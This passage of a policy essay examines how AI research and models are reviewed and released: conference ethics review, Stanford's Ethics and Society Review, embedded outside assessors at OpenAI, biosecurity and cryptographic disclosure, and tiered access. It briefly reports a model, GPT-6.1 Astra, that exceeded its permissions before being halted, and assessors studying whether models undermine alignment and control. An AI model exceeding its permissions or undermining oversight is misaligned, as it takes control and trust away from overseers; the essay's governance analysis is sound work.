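The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) raised a similar worry, that impact statements would become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. It recommended that researchers publish their expected results, including social effects, before they begin. It also proposed keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject as too risky, with information about the authors' institutions, partly to check whether reviewers discriminate.

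Such a record could also help expose companies that use safety as a pretext for secrecy, as Crootof feared some would. Partnership on AI noted that outsiders find it hard to tell this from genuine caution. A company might even be tempted to call a study too risky to publish when it shows that one of the company's products does harm.

### What happened when conferences asked about harm

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried a version of this in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and there was little official guidance on how to write it, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

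Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement, but they could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

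Analyses of the statements, including *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), found that authors varied in how much they discussed harms and limitations. This was partly because people understood the question differently. Partnership on AI reported that some authors wrote only about benefits, as they would in an American grant application, while others thought the conference wanted only harms.

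In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions specifically about negative societal impacts, as well as reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. The new wording removed the confusion about benefits, but authors can complete a checklist without much thought.

The statements and the checklist don't show whether reviewers change the research itself. The best evidence comes from another conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 ICLR submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 that later appeared elsewhere.

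In 217 of the 446 papers, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. In just 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety test.

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One of the three authors who agreed to interviews described review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

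The 17% figure probably understates the influence of ethics review, because it leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag and papers that authors improved before the same conference accepted them. Some of the flags may also have been mistaken, since in most of the 25 histories only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern. Still, the dropped concessions suggest that authors respond to reviewers' power over acceptance more than to their arguments. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and how they responded to it.

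### Why early review can change more

By the time a conference reviews a paper, the researchers have chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Reviewers can ask for different wording or an extra test, but redesigning the project would waste months of work. If reviewers reject the paper, the researchers can submit it elsewhere.

In March 2019, Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where members of the AI community acted as review panels for an imaginary company, deciding whether to publish inventions such as a system that generates realistic video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that refusing to publish might delay similar work by only months or years, because other laboratories were making similar progress, so it made sense to ask what defenders could do with the extra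 time. Many participants thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

Twenty researchers answered a short survey afterwards. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some favoured sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricts publication, it should have common rules rather than leave each organisation to invent its own.

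At the voice-cloning company, a reviewer at the design stage could ask that the tool copy a voice only after its owner reads a random sentence aloud, and that every recording carry a hidden mark so that a bank could recognise a fake. Both changes are easy to make at that point. If the first review takes place a week before the launch, the engineers may have to rebuild the product to add them, and the reviewer will probably get a short delay or a warning label instead. A delay still helps if the banks use it to change how they identify callers.

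Late review is still essential for problems that only testing can reveal. OpenAI's staff could not have known at the design stage that GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its permissions, because they had to train the model before they could test it. Early review is more useful for deliberate choices, such as what to build, whose data to use and what form the release should take.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

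American universities have institutional review boards, which protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Many AI projects have no such participants, so nobody reviews them. Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's first year.

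The review works because the AI institute at Stanford that runs it releases grants only after researchers have completed it. Researchers first write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In early versions, many named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers added a second part, in which researchers state the principles that people in their field should follow and explain how the project applies them.

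A faculty panel drawn from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy, reviews the proposals. At least two members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 back for a response: all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller ones. Three of the smaller projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

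One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would replace teachers with them, and whether a system designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to testing them with diverse groups of students.

The panel got less from a team developing a way to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised to explain in every paper why its privacy protections matter. That may influence other researchers, but it would not stop a company from building the same device without the protections.

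Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All were willing to go through the review again. In interviews, researchers asked for more guidance on how to think through the risks.

These results are encouraging but limited. They are the researchers' own opinions, there was no comparison group, and some researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues also designed the process they studied, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews. The 58% cannot be compared directly with the 17% at ICLR, which was based on actual changes in the papers.

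The Stanford panel can recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but the institute decides. The panel supported every proposal in its first year, so that year does not show whether the institute would have followed a recommendation to refuse one.

### Outside reviewers inside the company

A university panel can be fairly independent of the people it reviews. Such independence is much harder to arrange at a company whose models are secret and valuable. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised outside testing only when it thought a release needed it and when such testing was "available and feasible".

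In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

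OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

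Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that the assessors would not have an employee's access. However, Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can find out if OpenAI kept something from its assessors.

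The assessors' job is to investigate and report, not to approve releases. They are studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which covers slow social effects such as emotional dependence. The pilot therefore does little about the harms that are hardest to foresee.

### Who should be able to refuse

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, scientists mostly praised the decision but not the way the company had made it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the company's willingness to stop, but said such choices should not depend only on a voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules written by governments, not by AI companies. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people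 were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with faulty brakes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting without a new law. Each company would name the person responsible for every important decision and record who challenged it beforehand. It would also report how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop a release. Any company could start publishing this immediately. A later contract could give an outside supervisor that power, and a law could eventually make the arrangement permanent.

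The companies have some good reasons for keeping the release decision. Their staff know the models best and can fix them. OpenAI's framework makes the same leaders responsible for approving a release and funding its safeguards, so they cannot blame someone else if the safeguards are inadequate. Some people in the industry compare outside evaluators to financial auditors, who ask hard questions but do not run the business. Giving a company time to repair a security flaw before an assessor publishes it also protects the public.

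A single supervisor with a veto over every developer could also weaken commercial competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argues that such competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The same document proposes shared safety standards, so OpenAI does not object to all common rules.

An outside supervisor could also be too cautious. It will refuse too often if people blame it for every accident but never for blocking a useful product. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out.

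These are good reasons for companies to do most of the testing and all of the repairs, but weaker reasons for giving a company the last word, because it earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm. A limited power to refuse might be a reasonable compromise. An outside reviewer could hold a release for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and the chief executive would have to answer the objection in writing before going ahead. For a hosted model, the company could then make the final decision. For open weights, which nobody can recall, it would make more sense for the refusal to stand until the company has resolved the objection.

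## How biology, computer security and cryptography publish dangerous results

Biologists and computer security researchers had procedures for dangerous results long before AI developers needed them. Biologists have tried removing details from papers and sharing those details only with approved readers. Security researchers tell the maker of a faulty product first and the public later. Academic cryptographers usually published everything, but in 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began holding back some of their results.

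### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. In December its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Its advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed and both journals held the papers back.

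The journals accepted the cuts in principle, but Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they wanted the American government to first develop a way to pass the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set this up quickly, because someone would have to hold the details and decide who could see them. They advised publishing both papers in full.

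The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB (2012) said that additional information had changed how it weighed the risks and benefits. According to NIH (2012), the board had considered material including clarifications in the manuscripts, the views of flu specialists, unpublished data on the disease and security information.

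Some of this information made the work look less dangerous. For example, Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. Other information made publication look more useful. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka told reporters that the board now better understood what the work meant for public health. Viruses already circulating in birds needed few further changes to spread through the air, so health agencies had good reason to look for those changes.

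CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. He eventually got a licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute delayed the details by about half a year but kept none of the essential ones secret.

### The rules that followed

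The government issued its first general policy on such research on March 29, 2012, the day the board's meeting began. The policy covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease spread more easily. A second policy in 2014 gave universities similar duties.

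In October 2014 the government also stopped funding some experiments that could make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review for proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic germ. A policy published in May 2024 combined the two kinds of review. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, a deadline the White House missed. He also suspended federal funding for this type of dangerous experiment until the new policy was ready.

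These rules mostly apply before an experiment begins, which avoids the problem the board faced in 2011, when the viruses already existed and two journals had the manuscripts. But the rules rely on lists of known germs and kinds of experiment, so they can miss a danger that nobody has listed, as AI companies' safety frameworks can.

### An outside body that holds the details

The mechanism that journal editors wanted in 2012 now exists for at least one AI study. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous genes, such as those for toxins. Microsoft researchers and colleagues at several other organisations asked whether AI could get around this screening by redesigning a protein so that its genetic sequence looked unfamiliar but the protein might still work.

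*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports that thousands of AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past the software used to screen DNA orders. The researchers designed the variants on computers and made none of them. Before publishing, they worked with the makers of the screening software to improve it, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The group's companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, explains that DNA orders are a good place to intervene because a digital design becomes a physical substance at that step.

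Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues had data and code that other scientists needed to check the study but that criminals might use to evade screening. The researchers gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, and sorted it into tiers by how dangerous it could be.

Researchers can apply to IBBIS for access by giving their identity, institution and intended use. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The restrictions have no fixed end date, but IBBIS can lift them when the risk falls. Microsoft gave money to keep the system running, and another trusted organisation is supposed to take over if IBBIS closes.

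This arrangement solves several of the problems that the WHO's experts raised. Microsoft does not decide alone who may check its work, and the restrictions can end. IBBIS is not entirely independent of the study, though, because one of the paper's lead authors, Tessa Alexanian, works there. Reviewers could also favour applicants from well-known institutions. The system protects only what the team withheld, and protein-design tools remain publicly available, so the repaired screening probably protects the public more than restricting the data does.

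AI developers could use this method for dangerous files that are useful to only a few researchers, such as test questions about biological weapons, collections of successful jailbreaks and records of how a model carried out an attack. The method is harder to apply to a model itself, because most of a model's benefits come from wide use.

### Report, repair, publish

Computer security researchers argued for years about whether to publish flaws at once or keep them secret. Most settled on coordinated disclosure, which *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes as a compromise between these positions. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, then publishes it after an embargo, a period in which the maker can prepare and distribute a fix. Google's Project Zero security team normally allows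 90 days.

The publication deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw. Without one, a company could leave a flaw in place for years because few customers know about it. Once the flaw is published, customers can see why they need the update, and other engineers can learn to avoid the mistake.

The procedure can also work when AI finds the flaw. In May 2026 The Next Web reported that Google had discovered a criminal group's method for bypassing the two-step login of a popular administration tool. Google believed the group had used an AI model to develop the method, and worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack.

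A flaw is much harder to fix when it is in hardware that many companies use. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. The early runs left traces that a malicious program could use to work out other programs' secrets, such as passwords. The flaws affected most computers and phones, so the makers of chips, operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to prepare fixes together.

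Technology companies kept the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws secret for seven months, far longer than the usual 90 days, and planned to publish them on January 9, 2018. But programmers develop Linux in public, and outsiders noticed an unusually urgent change to it. Journalists and researchers began to work out the reason, so the companies published on January 3.

Some organisations, including smaller cloud companies and the American government's cybersecurity team, found out only when the public did. Intel had told some large customers earlier, including Chinese companies. The repairs also slowed some computers, and Intel had to tell customers to stop installing an early update because it made machines restart unexpectedly.

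The embargo still did a lot of good, since the largest companies had fixes ready or nearly ready when the news came out. But including more companies made a leak more likely, and those left out had to start work on their fixes late. Several teams had also found the flaws independently, so the companies could not have kept them secret forever.

### Google's proof with a hidden method

Cryptographers have an even harder problem, because replacing a common form of encryption takes years. On March 31, 2026, Google published a new estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, messages and cryptocurrencies. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines, but nobody has yet built one large enough for this attack.

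Google estimated that a quantum computer could break a Bitcoin key with fewer than 500,000 qubits (its basic physical units), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. A machine prepared in advance might do this in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes forge a transaction before the original went through.

Google's team had previously published its methods along with such estimates. This time it consulted the American government and withheld the quantum circuits, the exact sequences of operations for the attack. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explain that defenders need the estimate to know how soon they must act, while attackers need the circuits. They also worried that an unsupported estimate could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

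They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof covered the most expensive step of the attack and worked roughly like this:

1. Google published a digital fingerprint of its secret circuit. Any change to the circuit would change the fingerprint.
2. A program generated 9,000 random test problems from the circuit itself, so that Google could not choose easy ones.
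3. The program checked the circuit's answers and its size.
4. Other software produced a proof that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed. Anyone could check this proof without seeing the circuit.

The tests showed that the circuit worked on most inputs, which is enough for the attack. But outsiders also had to trust the checking software, and it had bugs. In April, the security company Trail of Bits described in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) how it had used the bugs to forge a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's. This circuit supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations (Ivezic, 2026, *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its estimate.

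The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published similarly efficient circuits. Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's version, congratulated him. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the team had expected someone to work out the method within the year, because one of Google's earlier papers contained the key idea.

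Gidney now thinks it was a mistake to announce a solution while keeping it secret, because the announcement attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

His argument is convincing for this case, since two months of secrecy helps little when defenders need years. Google's own target for replacing its vulnerable encryption is 2029. But the proof let outsiders check the size of the threat immediately, and a better-kept secret might have lasted longer. AI developers face a similar problem when they publish a model's test scores but not its weights, because competitors can learn from the scores what is possible.

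### Five disclosures in one year

AI companies made several other cryptographic discoveries in 2026, and they disclosed more when an attack could not harm systems in use:

| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March | None until someone builds a large quantum computer | The estimate and a proof, without the circuits |
| Anthropic, July | None | Full details of an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, with working code |
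| Google DeepMind, early November | Only to old 1024-bit RSA keys | Which keys had become cheaper to attack, and that larger ones remained secure |
| Anthropic, November 30 | None in practice | Mathematical results, after a private review |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December | Not immediate, but otherwise undisclosed | That weaknesses exist, without the affected algorithms or methods |

Anthropic had good reason to publish everything in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the findings did not affect any production systems. HAWK was still a candidate in an American standards competition, which exists partly to find such flaws before anyone relies on a method. Publishing the code let other cryptographers confirm Anthropic's result.

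RSA is another common form of encryption, and longer keys make it harder to break. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers and found cheaper ways to forge signatures and to recover keys. DeepMind could name the affected keys with less risk than usual, because American standards had ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures more than a decade earlier. Unlike Google's estimate in March, the announcement concerned attacks that run on ordinary computers, but anyone still using the affected keys could switch to longer ones that were already widely available.

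On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, the company had shown them to the government and to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects (GeekRadar, *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group*, 2026). The group's first review, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the new attack on the current standards needed vastly more computing than existing attacks, which were already impractical. CIRG advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum methods.

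Even this short embargo caused trouble. An Anthropic engineer shared a link to the group's unpublished statement, and people began guessing at its contents. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes speculation that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a much more important standard. By Monday morning, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim.

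### A warning without a name

Two days later the American government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed separate discoveries that weakened some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The agencies did not name the affected algorithms.

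Some organisations knew more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, in which he wrote that his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's technology chief confirmed that the discovery was valid and said he did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

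In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the people who knew the details had apparently promised to keep them secret, while NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, said very little. Everyone else had to guess, and he worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems.

On December 5 the two companies gave a few more details in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government and were withholding their methods. They also said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and they brought forward the deadline for replacing their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no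 ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries broke the affected cryptographic methods or only weakened them.

This secrecy is defensible because naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and owners of vulnerable systems can move to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. But owners who don't know which algorithm is affected can't tell which of their systems to replace first. The companies also gave no date for publishing the details, so the disclosure lacks the deadline that makes the usual procedure work.

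The companies also have to do more than keep their notes private, because another model of similar ability could find the same weaknesses. Both companies therefore said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from developing such attacks. They acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the weaknesses may not stay secret for long.

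### What AI developers can borrow

All these procedures work best when researchers can describe the hazard, someone can repair it, and only a small group needs the details. A jailbreak of a hosted model usually meets these conditions, because the person who finds it can tell the developer, who can block it and test the repair before the details become public. If the jailbreak works on an open-weights model, though, the developer cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Software flaws found by AI also meet the conditions, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing builds on this by giving selected organisations a powerful model to find flaws in their own software.

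These fields' publication practices fit a general-purpose model with unknown social effects much less well. A security researcher can report what is wrong with a specific product. In 2019 OpenAI could not have written such a report about the flood of low-grade articles, because nobody had identified the problem. The bird flu board had a far easier task, since it was judging two papers about one virus and received confidential evidence. Even so, six of its 18 voting members disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's paper.

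Even when a developer foresees a social harm, there may be nobody who can fix it. The voice-cloning company could sensibly use coordinated disclosure to tell banks about its tool three months before launch, so that they could stop identifying customers by voice. It could not do the same for a general loss of trust in recordings, because no organisation is responsible for that trust. A 90-day deadline would also be far too short for schools, courts or families to change their habits.

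Keeping the group of users small is just as hard. IBBIS can check every person who asks for a protein data set, but OpenAI could not check everyone who uses ChatGPT. If it tried, it would lose much of the benefit of releasing the model.

Developers can still borrow parts of these procedures for harms they don't understand. They can publish what they measured, such as how strongly a model persuades voters, while withholding the model. They can let an independently funded outside body decide which researchers may study the restricted version. They can also set a date for reconsidering the restriction, so that a temporary precaution does not become permanent by default.

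## Choosing who gets access, and when

A developer has many options between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. The voice-cloning company could publish a paper about its method this year, give the tool to two hospitals next year, and later sell it to audiobook publishers as an online service. Researchers already make such choices, mostly for practical or commercial reasons. Few publish everything needed to run or copy their system.

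### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a system into six levels of openness. At more open levels, outsiders can study the system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over how people use it.

| Level | Example | What the developer still controls | What outsiders can study | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
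| Fully closed | DeepMind's language model Gopher | Everything | Only what the developer publishes about it | There is nothing to undo |
| Staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Whether and when to take the next step | The versions released so far | It can cancel later steps but can't recall published weights |
| Hosted | The image generator Midjourney | Who uses the model, for what, and which version they get | Its responses to requests typed by hand | Yes, by closing the service |
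| API | GPT-3 in 2020 | The same, and what customers may build with it | Its responses to thousands of automated tests, and sometimes the effects of fine-tuning | Yes, by closing the service |
| Downloadable | Meta's language model OPT-175B | The licence terms, and who gets the first copies | The weights and the model's internal workings | No |
| Fully open | BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers | Almost nothing | The training data and code as well | No |

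An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to the model. Researchers can learn a lot this way. For example, they worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

Staged release is a timetable, which a developer can combine with the other levels. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a leak can end a stage before anyone has learned much from it.

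The developer can also limit access to approved people. This works better for a hosted service than for a downloadable model, because a company can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules but can't stop someone from sharing a copy they've downloaded. Even closing the whole service doesn't reverse all its effects, because a competitor may already have trained its own model on the outputs.

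### Structured access

Developers usually provide structured access through hosted services and APIs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can use the model's abilities but don't get the information they would need to rebuild it.

Shevlane argues that a developer can't limit people to harmless uses of a system by publishing some parts and withholding others. Microsoft researchers tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People couldn't use the model at all until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it for anything.

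Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, or apply them from outside, by vetting customers and capping the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. If the voice-cloning company requires customers to prove that a voice is theirs but lets them download the tool, a competent programmer can remove that requirement.

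The developer can also change the rules as it learns. OpenAI at first allowed some uses of GPT-3 (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case.

Structured access makes some research harder. Shevlane suggests that outside scientists could send the developer a program to analyse the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access in exchange for confidentiality.

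### What people can use in practice

Solaiman came to think the debate paid too much attention to release. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a model is available from whether people can use it. Use depends on resources such as computing power, how easy the system is to operate, and whether it does what people need, for example in their own language.

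Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but in early 2025 the chips needed to run even a compressed version cost at least $200,000. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model. Most individuals can therefore use such models only through a company that hosts them, and the host can monitor their use much as the developer of a closed model would. But large criminal groups and governments can afford their own hardware.

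Conversely, a simple interface can make a closed model more useful to an unskilled criminal than open weights would be, so the level on Solaiman's gradient is only a rough guide to risk. The cost of running a model also falls over time, and other people may make smaller versions, so a model that few people can run today may be one that anyone can run in a year or two.

Recent proposals try to base access to AI systems on how dangerous they are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could download limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, with stricter checks for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could download them. Toh and Jain would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and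 safety record, then put it in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates.

Toh and Jain argue for the strictest tier partly because researchers have removed a large open model's safety training for less than $200 in computing costs. They have not tested their tiers, and they want regulators to run them, which would require countries to agree on where the boundaries lie.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

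On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave early access to organisations that maintain important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

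The programme was meant to give defenders a head start by letting them use a capability before the public, and therefore likely attackers, could get it. Anthropic expected that others would soon have models with similar abilities, including some people who would not take care to use them safely.

The partners found flaws quickly. The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as a similar scan with an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148.

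Mozilla's result is the clearest success, because the company repaired what it found. Elsewhere, repairs fell behind. Anthropic acknowledged that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity (2026), who follows the project for the security company VulnCheck, noted that Anthropic published a ledger of its disclosures in May but didn't update it until the project was almost five months old.

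Some secrecy is unavoidable because a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But Anthropic could have published regular totals of flaws found, confirmed and fixed without naming any product. Those figures would show whether the head start was making people safer.

### How big the jump was

Schneier also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that he was partly right. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. The evidence for a large jump in ability is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

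Epoch AI, a research group, combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both scored near the maximum.

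The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a clear improvement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the gain was greatest in simulations of attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model that AISI tested had completed it.

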